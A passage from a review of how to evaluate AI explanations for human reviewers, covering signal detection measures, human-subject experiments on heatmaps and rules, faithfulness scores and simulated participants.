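| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong outputs caught (of 20) | 10 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 78% | 80% |
| Error detection | 50% | 20% |

The reviewers with explanations caught only 4 errors, while the others caught 10. The reviewers with explanations still have higher accuracy because they accepted eight more right outputs, and right outputs outnumber wrong ones four to one. If a paper reported only accuracy, this result would look like a small success. Someone who accepted all 100 outputs without looking at them would also score 80%.

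Accuracy counts missing an error and rejecting a correct output as equally bad. The group without explanations missed 10 errors and rejected 12 correct outputs, while the group with explanations missed 16 errors and rejected 4 correct outputs. The group with explanations therefore did better only if missing an error is less than about 1.33 times as bad as rejecting a correct output. In most oversight jobs, missing an error is far more than 1.33 times as bad.

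Reporting error detection on its own wouldn't solve the problem, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise, offers a measure that takes both kinds of mistake into account. It assumes that each output gives the reviewer some impression of how wrong it looks. Wrong outputs look worse on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer rejects anything that looks worse than some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

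$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here a hit means rejecting a wrong output, and a false alarm means rejecting a right one. The function z takes a proportion and gives the point below which that proportion of a normal distribution lies, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Half of the distribution lies below the mean, so z(0.50) is 0, and 15% lies more than 1.04 standard deviations below the mean, so z(0.15) is −1.04.

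Without explanations, reviewers rejected 10 of the 20 wrong outputs and 12 of the 80 right ones, so d′ = z(0.50) − z(0.15) = 0 + 1.04 = 1.04. With explanations, d′ = z(0.20) − z(0.05) = −0.84 + 1.64 = 0.80. Accuracy rose, but the reviewers became worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

A second quantity, the criterion, measures where the reviewer puts the threshold:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})\right]$$

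In the example, the threshold rises from 0.52 to 1.24, which means that reviewers with explanations needed an output to look much worse before they rejected it. This shift explains most of the drop in the number of wrong outputs they caught. If d′ had stayed at 1.04 and only the threshold had moved, reviewers who rejected 5% of the right outputs would have caught only about 5 of the 20 wrong ones.

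These two problems need different remedies. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains how the best threshold depends on the payoffs for each outcome, so a manager might correct a lenient threshold by changing the instructions or the incentives. Neither change would help much if the explanation has made right and wrong outputs look more alike.

Papers define hits in different ways. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. This definition leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of the criterion. The paper also counts only cases where the person's first decision differed from the AI's, because it is hard to tell whether advice had any influence when the two already agreed.

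The formula fails when a reviewer rejects everything or nothing, because z(0) and z(1) are infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, as *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does in an experiment on telling AI teammates from human ones. This correction can mislead when there are unequal numbers of right and wrong outputs. With 80 right and 20 wrong, a reviewer who accepts everything would get a corrected d′ of about 0.5, despite not distinguishing right outputs from wrong ones. With 50 of each, the corrected value would be 0.

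Shifts in the threshold also occur in real experiments. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, with simulated AI advice that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the five arms, but the threshold did. People who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was present, with a criterion 0.19 lower than that of people who had no AI. When the recommendation came with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, the criterion was 0.34 lower. An experiment that measured only accuracy would have missed this change. In the forensic work that inspired the task, such a shift would mean more false accusations.

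### Belief in wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can use explanations to tell an image classifier's correct predictions from its incorrect ones. The researchers ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. The main set of photographs showed birds that few non-experts could identify, and the researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought it was correct.

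The experiment tested four methods. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heatmaps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the photograph to patches of training images. The d′ values below are calculated from each method's average results.

| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.15 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.50 |
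| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.53 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.09 |

With every method, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, meaning that people who see an explanation tend to believe the prediction. However, the study had no group that saw predictions without explanations, so some of this belief may come from a general tendency to say yes. The researchers left that group out because, without species names or explanations, participants would have had no basis for judging the predictions. HIVE can therefore compare methods with each other and with guessing, but it can't show how much an explanation adds to a bare prediction.

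In a second task, participants saw four possible predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and picked the one they thought was correct. Grad-CAM heatmaps helped them only when the model had been right. In those cases they picked correctly 71% of the time, compared with 26% when the model had been wrong. Guessing would have given 25%.

Kim and colleagues simplified some of the explanations in HIVE. A full ProtoTree explanation involves up to 10 decisions, and pilot participants found it overwhelming, so the study asked about only the last two. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE misrepresents how such models classify images, for instance by hiding how strongly each patch matched, and that people are unreliable when they rate vague qualities on fine scales. If the objection is right, the low scores for ProtoPNet and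 ProtoTree may partly reflect what HIVE left out. But reviewers may find the complete explanation as overwhelming as the pilot participants did, in which case testing it would hardly have raised the scores.

### What response time shows

Suppose the reviewers in the earlier example take 40 seconds per output without explanations and 25 seconds with them. The explanations may have made each check easier, or the reviewers may have read a plausible reason and skipped the check. Error detection helps distinguish these possibilities, which the times alone can't do. If detection had stayed at 50%, the explanations would have saved 15 seconds per output without causing reviewers to miss more errors. Because it fell to 20%, at least some of the time saved came from less checking. Reviewers spent 400 seconds for each error they caught without explanations and 625 seconds with them.

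A slow answer is just as ambiguous. The reviewer may have been working through the evidence, confused by the explanation, or taking a break.

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) avoided much of this ambiguity by designing a task in which accuracy hardly varied. Participants read sets of if-then rules describing the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, whom nobody could already know about. They used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or say whether a change in the alien's circumstances would change the recommendation. The researchers told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and analyzed times only for correct answers, so a quick wrong guess could not make a set of rules look easy.

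The researchers varied the rules in several ways and measured the extra response time. Each additional line added about 1 second, and each additional term in a rule's outcome added about 2. These two effects were significant in only one of the two settings, food or medicine. Each newly defined concept, such as a name for a combination of symptoms that later rules referred to, added about 6 seconds in both. Repeating a condition in more of the rules had no significant effect. Participants were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a combination of conditions in full than when they named it and defined it separately.

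This result is useful because a designer might have expected short rules with named concepts to be easier to read. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues think their instructions led people to take longer when the task was harder, rather than make more mistakes. In pilot studies with time limits, accuracy fell sharply. The same extra complexity might therefore cause more mistakes instead of longer checks in a busy review queue.

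The experiment has two limits as evidence about oversight. Participants could learn the aliens' preferences only from the rules, so the study could not include a group without an explanation and compares explanations only with each other. Lage and colleagues also recruited 900 people but analyzed only 367, mostly excluding people who failed the practice questions. This removed people who were rushing through for the money, which makes sense in a study of how long careful reading takes. In an oversight experiment, the same filter could remove the reviewers who skip the explanation, whose behavior the researchers most need to observe.

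Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, report accuracy, time and overreliance side by side. In their first experiment, 159 people chose medicines for sick aliens, and the AI's average score was 0.70. Some saw the AI's recommendation and explanation with the puzzle, some saw them only after giving an answer of their own, and a mixed group got a random version, or no AI, on each puzzle. These are the results without time pressure:

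| Arm | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.58 | 63 | – |
| Advice with the puzzle | 0.74 | 48 | 0.51 |
| Advice after a first answer | 0.75 | 65 | 0.37 |
| Mixed | 0.70 | 61 | 0.59 |

The experiment measured overreliance as the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that participants followed. Participants who saw the advice with the puzzle were as accurate as those who answered first, and 17 seconds faster, but they followed about half of the poor recommendations, compared with 37% in the other group. This last difference may be due to chance, because the paper reports a significant difference in overreliance only between the mixed group and those who answered first. In the second experiment, with 316 new participants, people who over-relied more also answered faster, so a fall in average response time can be a warning sign of overreliance.

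### Do simulation and opinions predict decisions?

Simulation would be a convenient substitute for the real task if the same kind of explanation worked best in both. Buçinca and colleagues tested this with their photographs of meals. Besides the decision experiment, they ran a simulation experiment in which 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. Both experiments used two kinds of explanation. One showed four meals that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognized.

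In the simulation experiment, participants correctly predicted the AI's decision 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. They preferred the similar meals by 62% to 38%, and more participants trusted the AI that showed similar meals. A designer with only these results would have chosen to show similar meals because people preferred them.

When people made their own decisions, their preference reversed, and 63% favored the ingredient lists. They performed about equally well with either explanation when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they got 63% of the answers right with similar meals but only 48% with the ingredient lists most of them preferred. The simulation task had not shown this difference in how often people overcame the AI's errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

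Their proposed reason is that people have to study the explanation to do the simulation task, but can make a decision after only glancing at the recommendation. A smaller study gives this some support. When 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the similar meals, as participants in the simulation experiment had. Talking through each choice may have made them engage more with the explanations.

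This result shows that two kinds of explanation can tie in simulation but differ greatly in error detection. It comes from only one task, so it doesn't show that simulation always misleads. Participants' opinions may not be a better guide, since Hase and Bansal found no evidence in their experiment that people's ratings of an explanation predicted whether it would help them answer correctly.

### How many people, how to pay them, and how to assign them

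The number of judgments an experiment needs depends heavily on which outcome it measures. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in accuracy from 78% to 80%, researchers would need about 6,500 judgments per arm. Detecting the fall in d′ from 1.04 to 0.80 would take nearly 4,000 per arm. The fall in error detection from 50% to 20% would require only about 40 judgments of wrong outputs per arm, or about 200 judgments per arm if one output in five is wrong. These figures assume that the judgments are independent, so an experiment in which each person makes many judgments would need more.

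Few researchers calculate how many participants they need. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) reviewed 220 user studies of explanations and found that 88% gave no reason for their sample size. Copying the size of an earlier study is risky because the number needed varies enormously. *OpenHEXAI* (2024) calculated that detecting the differences in accuracy it had observed between six arms would take 154 participants for a dataset on credit applications and 22,395 for another dataset. Running a study often costs less than people expect. One of the Grad-CAM studies in HIVE cost $70 for 50 participants, at $12 an hour, although designing the study and building the screens took much more effort.

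Pay can also change the behavior that researchers are trying to measure. A participant paid a flat fee earns more per hour by answering faster, and so has a reason to skip the explanation. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies with online workers. Of these, 47 described both a base payment and a bonus, and most gave no reason for the amounts.

A bonus for accuracy isn't enough to fix this. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) observes that the usual scheme rewards a correct final answer whether the participant worked it out or simply followed the AI. In the example with 100 outputs, someone who accepts everything would be rewarded for 80 correct verdicts, and a careful reviewer without explanations for 78. If each caught error counted four times as much as a correctly accepted output, the careful reviewer would earn 108 points and the other person still 80.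 This weighting is closer to the incentives of a job where missed errors have serious consequences.

Finally, researchers have to decide whether to randomize people or cases. If they assign each person to one arm, that person sees the same kind of screen throughout, much as a reviewer would at work. But people differ widely in skill and caution, so each arm needs many people. If researchers randomize the screen for each case, they can compare each person's results across versions and need fewer participants, though what someone learns from one version can carry over to the next.

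Mixing the versions can also change how people treat each one. In the second experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, some participants always saw the AI's advice with the puzzle, while others saw it on only some puzzles. Without time pressure, participants who saw advice on only some puzzles relied more on wrong advice, and answered faster, than those who always saw it. An experiment that randomized the screen for each case would therefore have overstated how much people over-rely on a tool that is always there.

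## Do better faithfulness scores predict better human performance?

Researchers can test this by scoring explanations automatically, showing them to people, and checking whether people do better with the ones that score higher. Most such experiments compare explanation methods already in use, usually heatmaps on photographs, and find weak or contradictory relationships between scores and performance. One experiment instead changed only how correct the explanations were. People did much worse when the explanations were badly wrong, but fewer than half of the participants did well even with perfect explanations.

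### Heatmaps and similar photographs

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 online participants whether an image classifier had labeled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence score. Some also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best supports the label. Others saw the three most similar training photographs with the same label. Another group saw placebo heatmaps from a program that had no access to the classifier and highlighted the most eye-catching object in each picture.

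The photographs came either from ImageNet, a large collection covering 1,000 kinds of animals and objects, or from a harder set of 120 dog breeds. Average accuracy was as follows:

| Shown with the label and confidence score | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap unrelated to the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
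| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, similar photographs helped significantly more than Grad-CAM or the placebo, and neither real heatmap was significantly better than the placebo. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with similar photographs or Extremal Perturbation than with no explanation. The researchers had deliberately included many of the classifier's errors, so it was wrong about two thirds of the images. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, higher than any group scored on dogs. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of experiments with heatmaps, lists two other studies in which adding heatmaps to a confidence score did not help.

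Nguyen and colleagues then compared people's accuracy on each photograph with three automated scores for its heatmap. One was the pointing game, and the other two measured how well the highlighted area overlapped a box that people had drawn around the object. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 in every other case. People often judged the label correctly even when the heatmap missed the object, presumably because they could see what was in the picture.

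These correlations are weaker evidence about faithfulness than they look, because overlap with a box measures plausibility, and a faithful heatmap can have low overlap. The researchers calculated the correlations only for photographs that the classifier had labeled correctly, so the results can't show whether explanations with better scores help people catch errors. Each photograph also got only about two judgments per type of explanation, so its accuracy figure depended heavily on who happened to see it.

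### A method can be best on one task and useless on another

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) used deletion scores, which come closer to measuring faithfulness. Their 1,150 online participants tried to learn how a model classified photographs. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the model's predictions, then predicted its output on seven new ones. Some saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw any during the test, so participants could not get the answer from a heatmap.

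The researchers chose three tasks that represent different reasons for wanting an explanation:

- Huskies and wolves: the model relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and participants had to discover this bias.
- Leaves: the model distinguished two plant families whose leaves have similar shapes, and participants had to learn which details it used.
- Foxes: the model often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to work out when it would fail.

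Colin and colleagues measured usefulness by dividing each group's accuracy by that of a group without heatmaps and combining the results over the three rounds. A value of 1.00 means the heatmaps made no difference.

| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
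| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Heatmaps clearly helped on two of the three tasks. By the last round with huskies and wolves, people who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps correctly predicted the model's output 84% of the time, compared with 63% for people without heatmaps. Unrelated heatmaps did not produce such gains, so the benefit came from the content of the explanations. No method helped on the fox task. Grad-CAM had the highest score on huskies and wolves and the lowest on foxes.

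Deletion scores did not predict these results. The fox task's deletion scores showed no distinctive pattern that could explain why heatmaps failed there. On the two tasks where heatmaps helped, the least useful methods were among those with the best deletion scores. Colin and colleagues describe the overall relationship between deletion scores and usefulness as weak and possibly negative. But with only six methods per task, a correlation within one task must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

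They suggest that heatmaps failed on foxes because a heatmap shows which parts of an image the model used but not which features of those parts mattered. If the heatmap highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, a person still doesn't know whether the model is using their length, shape or color. This explanation is supported by two findings: the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike on the fox task than on the others, and methods were less useful when those regions looked more alike. The idea is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three tasks, and any other difference between the fox task and the others would produce a similar correlation.

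### Why comparing methods can't isolate faithfulness

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three heatmap methods using people's opinions and performance and automated scores. The analysis covered 166 graduates in information and communication technology, each of whom saw heatmaps from one method. For each of 12 kinds of object, participants saw three photographs with heatmaps, estimated how often the classifier got that kind of object right, and predicted which of six more photographs it would label correctly.

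The three kinds of evaluation gave three different answers:

- Opinions: people were about equally satisfied with all three methods and trusted them about equally.
- Performance: Grad-CAM came first. Estimates of the classifier's accuracy were off by about 18 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20 with Guided Backpropagation and 21 with LIME.
- Automated scores: Guided Backpropagation came first on four of seven, including deletion. Grad-CAM came first on two.

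Grad-CAM's lead was small. When people predicted whether the classifier would label a photograph correctly, they were wrong about 37% to 40% of the time with every method, compared with 50% for guessing.

Kares and colleagues also checked whether, within each method, people made better estimates when the heatmaps had better scores. Three of the scores were meant to measure faithfulness, which gave nine comparisons across the three methods. Four were statistically significant, but in two of those, better scores went with worse estimates. With LIME, for example, better deletion scores went with better estimates, but better insertion scores went with worse ones. Even the significant results are weak evidence, because they rest on only 12 kinds of object and the analysis did not allow for some kinds being harder to judge than others.

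The methods compared in these studies all differ in much more than faithfulness. Grad-CAM colors broad areas, LIME cuts out whole segments, and Guided Backpropagation mostly traces edges. Kares and colleagues showed the original photograph clearly behind the Grad-CAM heatmap, faintly behind LIME's and not at all behind Guided Backpropagation's. To compensate, they put a separate copy of the photograph above every heatmap, but people with Grad-CAM still needed less effort to match the colors to the object. Grad-CAM may have done best because its heatmaps were easier to read.

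The automated scores may also have been wrong to rank Guided Backpropagation as the most faithful of the three methods. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that it failed the parameter-scrambling check described earlier. The mismatch between the scores and human performance in the Kares experiment could therefore be due to bad scores as much as to faithfulness being irrelevant.

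An older experiment, described in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), has the same ambiguity. Researchers showed 50 people heatmaps for models in which it was roughly known which of two concepts mattered more. People identified the right concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The heatmaps may have misrepresented the models, or people may have misread accurate heatmaps. To find out which happened, an experimenter needs explanations that look alike and whose correctness is known exactly.

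### An experiment that changed only correctness

Baer and colleagues built such explanations by simulating both the data and the AI. Each case was a jagged curve of 200 points, and somewhere in it they added either a peak or a valley 30 points wide. The simulated AI put curves with an added peak in Class A and curves with an added valley in Class B. The rest of the curve rose and fell by similar amounts, so people could not easily find the added peak or valley without help.

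A heatmap over the curve highlighted the region that had supposedly driven the decision. In a fully correct heatmap, this region lined up with the added peak or valley. To make a heatmap less correct, the researchers slid the region sideways, by about 4.5 points for 85% overlap, 9 points for 70% and 13.5 points for 55%. All the heatmaps had the same colors, noise and smoothness. The curves did not represent anything, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge.

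The researchers randomly assigned 200 people with university degrees to one of the four levels. Participants practiced on 20 curves, predicting the AI's decision and then seeing the answer, before predicting 20 more without feedback. The heatmap showed where to look but not which class the curve belonged to, so participants still had to learn the rule. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Overlap with the true region | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Stated the rule correctly |
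|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 of 48 |

Baer and colleagues tested each planned comparison for a drop in accuracy, and also tested whether they could rule out a drop of 10 percentage points or more, which equals two extra mistakes in 20 curves. Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, and significantly lower at 70% than at 85%. They found no significant drop between 70% and 55%, and could rule out one as large as 10 points.

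They interpret this as a threshold. Somewhere between 100% and 70% overlap, the heatmaps stopped helping people predict the AI, and making them worse after that changed little. The heatmaps did stop helping, but the flat part of the curve needs a cautious reading. At 70% overlap, people were only 4.4 points above guessing, so accuracy could not have fallen by 10 points unless the worse heatmaps pushed them below chance. In a job where people can still do fairly well with a 70% correct explanation, a further loss of correctness might do more damage.

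The step from 100% to 85% is the most relevant to developers, because they usually choose between methods that are all reasonably good. It is also the step whose effect the experiment could not settle. Average accuracy was 6.6 points lower at 85%, but the confidence interval runs from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. The researchers had planned for a standard deviation of about 17 points, but people given fully correct heatmaps varied much more. If the true difference is 6.6 points, an experiment would need about 125 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

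### The average hides two groups

The 51 participants given fully correct heatmaps averaged 69%, but few scored near that average. Of these participants, 23 got at least 80% right, while many of the others stayed close to guessing. Luck can't explain the high scores, since someone guessing on 20 curves has less than a 1% chance of getting at least 16 right. In the groups with 70% and 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%, and the standard deviations were close to the 11 points that guessing would produce.

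So lower correctness mainly reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI. Even with a fully correct heatmap, some participants did not learn to do so. Some of those who failed may not have understood what the heatmap was for. When the researchers asked what pattern the AI used, 23 of the 200 participants mentioned only the highlighted areas, for instance that the AI focused on the hot parts, and not the shape of the curve.

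Predicting the AI and stating its rule were also different skills. Of the 23 high scorers with fully correct heatmaps, 12 stated the rule correctly, 9 named a wrong pattern and 2 named none. At 85% overlap, 17 people stated the rule, but only 8 of them reached 80% accuracy. Some of this mismatch may be noise, because an abstract shape is hard to describe in a sentence and a passing mention of "peaks" could count as correct. But only asking people to explain the AI would have missed 11 of the 23 high scorers with fully correct heatmaps.

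All four groups saw a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether the 70% and 55% heatmaps misled people or just failed to inform them. A group without heatmaps would have helped tell these apart. The simulated AI also always followed the true rule for the task, so the results only cover how well people predict a model. Catching its mistakes may depend on other things.

### Ratings are not performance

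The heatmaps would have seemed much more helpful if judged by whether participants said they understood the AI. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how it worked. At 70% overlap, 40% still agreed, although average accuracy was barely above guessing. At 55% overlap, 37% agreed.

People's self-ratings correlated with their accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43 when the heatmaps were fully correct. The correlations were mostly close to zero with less correct heatmaps. Even with fully correct heatmaps, self-ratings had almost no relationship with accuracy among people who scored below 80%. Self-ratings were least informative about the people who most needed help, although these subgroups are small and the researchers treat the finding as exploratory.

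Liedeker and colleagues compared automated scores with people's ratings of counterfactual explanations. Their 167 participants rated 85 explanations of predictions about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Participants judged whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying, and whether the prediction seemed accurate.

Only one of seven automated scores, the trust score, correlated significantly with the combined rating overall, at 0.31. It measures how much closer the changed case lies to real examples of its new class than to examples of any other class. The other six scores had correlations below 0.1 in magnitude. People's preferences also varied with the subject. Liedeker and colleagues report that people preferred fewer and smaller changes in the mushroom explanations and more comprehensive changes in the obesity explanations. They found no clear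 pattern for heart disease.

Combining the scores did not help. The researchers tried all 127 possible combinations with five kinds of statistical model. One kind often failed to converge, and on average the other four predicted people's ratings of new explanations worse than guessing the average rating would. However, the researchers had only 25 or 30 explanations per subject, enough to detect correlations of about 0.5 or more but not smaller ones.

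This experiment is good evidence against using these scores to predict what people will like. It has less to do with faithfulness, because the researchers sampled only explanations whose proposed changes did change the model's prediction, so all 85 were correct in the most basic sense. No one performed a task with the explanations either, so a score might have predicted performance without predicting ratings, or ratings without performance.

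### What a weak correlation implies

Faithfulness may still matter to reviewers despite these results, because a score can fail to predict how well people do even when the property it is meant to measure has a large effect on their performance.

Noise is one reason. If both measurements contain random error, the correlation between them shrinks according to a standard formula:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

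Here $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of the two measurements, the share of the variation in each that is real and not random. Suppose the true correlation between faithfulness and people's accuracy is 0.5, the automated score has a reliability of 0.5, and the accuracy figures, based on a couple of judgments per photograph, have a reliability of 0.3. The observed correlation would then be about 0.19. These values are invented, but the resulting correlation is close to the one Nguyen and colleagues found for Grad-CAM on ImageNet.

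The result also depends on how widely the explanations vary in correctness. In Baer's experiment, a researcher who compared only the 100% and 55% heatmaps would have found a 16.5-point effect, but one who compared only the 70% and 55% heatmaps would have concluded that correctness has no effect. Experiments that compare popular methods usually cover an unknown part of this range. In the comparison by Kares and colleagues, insertion scores ran only from 0.85 to 0.90, and nobody knows how far apart those methods would be on Baer's scale.

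Many people can also do the task without the explanation. Anyone who recognizes a parrot can reject the label "bee-eater", so a more faithful heatmap would help them little. Even when people need the explanation, a correct one may make success possible without ensuring it. The means and standard deviations that Baer and colleagues published imply a correlation of about 0.35 between the correctness of the heatmap and a participant's accuracy. Correctness therefore accounts for only about 12% of the variation between people, even though this was a controlled experiment in which correctness was known exactly, varied widely and had a definite causal effect.

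Other experiments also found harm from plainly wrong explanations. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), people classified birds with help from an AI. According to Baer and colleagues, incorrect explanations made people less accurate, especially non-experts. In *Don't Be Fooled* (2025), Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues had 160 people identify architectural styles with no AI, with correct advice alone, or with correct advice and either a correct or an incorrect explanation. People performed worse with incorrect explanations, even though the advice was right. They also did worse when they later classified buildings on their own, apparently because they had learned the wrong features.

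In these two experiments, an "incorrect" explanation was wrong about birds or buildings, which is different from being unfaithful to the model. In the fraud example, an explanation that named the outdated browser would be faithful to the model but would give a bad reason to suspect fraud. The experiment by Baer and colleagues can't separate these two kinds of correctness either, because its AI always used the right rule. They propose varying the two independently, which would show whether people notice flawed reasoning when a faithful explanation reveals it. For oversight, that is probably the most important experiment still to do in this area.

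The evidence so far indicates that large losses of correctness in an explanation hurt people who depend on it, so developers should not ignore faithfulness. But among methods that are already reasonably faithful, current scores are a poor guide to which one will help people most. Raising a method's deletion score by a few points does not by itself show that it helps reviewers.

### The case for keeping the metrics separate

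Defenders of automated scores can reply that a faithfulness score is meant to check whether an explanation is true of the model, not to predict how well people perform with it. If a person misreads a true explanation, the fault lies with the display, the training or the person. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against conflating faithfulness with how convincing an explanation is to people, and judging faithfulness by human performance would risk a similar confusion. The rigged fraud display described earlier, which listed silly features whenever the model was wrong, would do very well in an experiment with reviewers even though its explanations were false.

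The defense works when someone needs accurate information about the model itself, as an engineer does when fixing it. It also works for rejecting methods. Adebayo and colleagues found that some heatmaps did not depend on the model, and they could conclude without a user study that such heatmaps are unsuitable for debugging it.

However, this defense assumes that the scores measure faithfulness, and nobody has established that they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that develops several such tests for language models, calls faithfulness an open validation problem because researchers use different proxies with different assumptions. For example, the deletion and insertion results in the Kares experiment conflict.

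The defense also doesn't cover the way many researchers use the scores. Baer and colleagues observe that researchers routinely report higher scores as evidence of better explanations and implicitly assume that users will benefit. Researchers who recommend a method to doctors or fraud analysts because of its deletion score are making a claim about those people that the score alone can't support.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that, for an isolated decision, it matters more whether an explanation lets a person verify the AI's answer than whether the explanation is faithful. Suppose the fraud screen's explanation is that the delivery address belongs to a parcel-forwarding company. The reviewer can look up the address and use that fact, whether or not it influenced the fraud score. A faithful list of weights might give the reviewer nothing to look up. The paper accepts that faithful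 explanations may help people learn over time what an AI is good and bad at. This matters more to a reviewer who handles hundreds of cases from the same model than to someone who consults it once.

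## Can a language model stand in for the human participant?

Experiments with people measure whether an explanation helps, but a researcher with ten explanation methods and five models can't recruit new participants for every combination. A simulated participant is a program that receives the explanations a person would see and does the same task, usually predicting the model's output. The researcher compares the program's accuracy with and without the explanations.

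Using a language model in place of human participants costs about as little as an automated faithfulness score. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) collected roughly 490,000 predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for about $7. One HIVE study with human participants cost ten times as much.

### An agent trained on what participants would see

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, introduced a method called SimEvals, which trains an ordinary machine learning model, the agent, to do the participant's task. For fraud review it would work like this:

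1. Collect many payments, each with its list of weighted features, and attach the right answer to the question that participants will face, such as whether the model flags the payment.
2. Train the agent to give that answer from the payment and the list. This corresponds to the practice round in an experiment with people.
3. Measure the agent's accuracy on new payments.

The researcher repeats these steps with each explanation method and with no explanation. If the agent does much better with one method, that method's explanations carry more information about the answer.

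Chen and colleagues compared agents with people on three tasks. The first was Hase and Bansal's test, in which people predicted a model's output on incomes. In the second, online participants said whether a model would give a piece of furniture a higher price if it were longer. In the third, they looked at plots of explanations and said whether a model's training data contained an error in which the average age had replaced some high earners' real ages. The second and third tasks had 20 people for each kind of explanation.

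| Task | Explanation | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| | None | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Furniture prices | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| Find the data error | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
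| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |

SHAP is another feature-attribution method, Anchors gives if-then rules, and a GAM is a model simple enough to show each feature's contribution directly. On the first two tasks, the agent had 16 training examples, about as many as people had.

Large gaps between explanations appeared in both the human and the agent results. LIME was best on furniture prices, and SHAP and GAM were best for finding the data error. These differences were statistically significant among people. The agent did not reliably reproduce small gaps. With 16 training examples, it ranked SHAP, GAM and no explanation on the furniture task in the same order as people did, but with 1,000 it ranked them in the reverse order.

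The agent was also far more accurate than people. With LIME, it found the data error 75.9% of the time, while people did no better than guessing, even though the plots contained the information they needed. Chen and colleagues therefore warn against using the agent's accuracy to predict people's accuracy. They recommend using SimEvals to choose which explanations to test on people.

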